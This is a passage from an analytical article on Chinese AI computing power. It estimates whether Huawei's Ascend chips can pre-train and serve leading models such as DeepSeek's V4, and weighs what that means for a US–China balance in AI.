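Using more chips also means more breakdowns. If each processor fails once every five years on average, a cluster of 10,000 has five or six failures a day, while a cluster with 4.5 times as many weaker chips has about 25. Any failure can stop a training run until engineers isolate the fault and restart from the last saved copy. Better software can shorten these interruptions. Huawei says it has cut daily training failures by 70 percent, but it has not said how many there were before.

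Linking chips together does not increase their supply. If Huawei put every 950DT chip that Epoch AI expects it to make in 2026 into Atlas 950 machines, it could build 39 of them.

### Can Chinese chips train a leading model?

DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, failed, and went back to Nvidia. Reuters reported that DeepSeek had used Ascends for some of the training of its next major model, V4, which came out in April 2026, but it is unclear which part. Developers first pre-train a model by having it learn to predict trillions of tokens of text. They then post-train it, largely by having it produce many answers and rewarding the good ones. Post-training is more like running a finished model, so Huawei's chips are better suited to it than to pre-training.

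In a leaked transcript of remarks to investors, Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei processors, which he considered equal to around 4,000 of Nvidia's latest. Cunningham checked this four-to-one ratio and found that it depends on the task.

| Task | Ascend chips needed to match one Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|
| Storing a model and reading it from memory | About 2 |
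| Raw arithmetic, or running a finished model | 3–5 |
| Training a leading model | 8–10 |

Liang's ratio is therefore reasonable for running models but much too favourable to Huawei for training. In training, every processor must keep exchanging updates with the others, so failures and slow connections waste more time. Cunningham concluded that 16,000 Ascends could serve DeepSeek's customers and handle much of its post-training, but that there was no evidence that DeepSeek had used them to pre-train V4.

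Meituan, a food-delivery company, offers better evidence that Chinese chips can do pre-training. It says it trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 domestic processors without ever having to return to an earlier saved version. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses about 48 billion for each token, so training it on 35 trillion tokens took around 10^25 operations, three times as many as V3 took. Meituan said each chip had less than 80 gigabytes of memory. Cunningham infers from this that the chips were probably Huawei's older 910Bs and that the run took about 33 days. The claim is plausible, but Meituan has not published the length of the run or how often chips failed. LongCat also performs only about as well as Google's smaller models, so it does not show that a Chinese cluster could produce a leading model.

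Cunningham estimated how long a model like K3 would take on the newer Ascend 950DT. The calculation is

days = *C* / (*n* × *s* × *u* × *a* × 86,400)

where *n* is the number of chips, *s* is the rated operations per second of each, *u* is the share of that speed the software achieves, *a* is the share of time the cluster is making progress, and 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. K3 would need about 2.4 × 10^25 operations. With 50,000 chips at 0.5 × 10^15 operations a second, a *u* of 30 percent and an *a* of 75 percent, the answer is 49 days, which matches Cunningham's estimate. The full range is 33 to 146 days. The same number of Nvidia's chips could do it in about five.

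A developer can tolerate a final training run of seven weeks. The same slowdown does more harm during the months of experiments beforehand, because researchers often need one result before they can choose the next test. Cunningham thinks a whole project on the scale of K3 would need 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950s for much of a year. One company developing one model would therefore use between a sixth and a third of the 950DTs Huawei is expected to make in 2026. China could probably train a few such models on its own chips, but not many at once.

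### Users, agents and experiments

In 2025 Heim correctly predicted that Chinese models would come close to American ones despite export controls, and argued that this would matter less than people thought. Even American companies used only a fraction of their computing power to train their leading models, so a country with few processors can still train a good one. The shortage limits how many copies of the model it can run. Heim thought of these copies as AI workers and estimated that the United States, with about ten times as much computing power, could run ten times as many.

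Demand for DeepSeek's models could quickly outgrow its supply of processors. Cunningham estimates that 16,000 Ascend processors could realistically process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day with the larger V4 Pro model, or 11 to 17 trillion if most requests went to the smaller V4 Flash. DeepSeek's paying customers use perhaps 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day, so this capacity is roughly enough for now.

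AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own, use far more tokens than people asking questions. Suppose China ran one agent for every ten workers, or about 70 million, and each read and wrote 10 million tokens a day, for a total of 700 trillion. At 4 trillion tokens a day for every 16,000 chips, that would take 2.8 million Ascends, almost twice Huawei's output in 2026. Using V4 Flash would cut the number to about 800,000. The agent figures are hypothetical, but the Chinese government aims for AI devices, agents and applications to reach more than 70 percent penetration across the economy by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030.

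The shortage also slows research. Liang reportedly blamed it for China's gaps in talent and applications as well as in models. With fewer processors, researchers run fewer experiments and learn less, and the best researchers prefer to work where they can try more ideas. This disadvantage will grow as AI systems take over more of the research, because those systems also need processors.

China can partly make up for its weaker hardware by using its processors efficiently. CAISI found that V4 cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. Chinese companies also have good opportunities to use AI in manufacturing, where the country is already strong. But American companies also run cheap open-weight models, which are available to everyone, and CAISI tested V4 on Nvidia chips. A cheaper model makes each processor more useful in both countries, and the United States has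 many more processors.

### What does a balance require?

A state needs a model close to the best when a single new ability could be decisive, and hacking is the clearest example. If an American model finds flaws that no Chinese model can find, China can't fix them until it catches up. Zhou Hongyi, who runs the Chinese security company 360, called this "one-way transparency". A six-month lag leaves the weaker side exposed for about that long each time, and can be dangerous even if the two countries' models look almost equal on ordinary tests.

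For most other purposes, total computing power is the better measure. It limits how many people and AI agents a state can serve, how many experiments its researchers can run, and how much software it can check for flaws. It is also much harder to catch up on, because new chip factories and memory lines take years, while a developer can copy a published method in weeks and distil a model in months. Computing power adds little to a state's strength if nobody uses it well, but a government can learn to use processors well faster than it can acquire them.

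China therefore has not balanced American power in AI, although its best models are close. It may not need to match the United States in everything. A state that mainly wants to protect itself could accept a model some months behind if it had enough processors to defend its networks and keep its economy competitive. Nobody knows how many processors that would take. The million or so H100e that China rents abroad should not be counted among them, because the United States could cut off access in a crisis.
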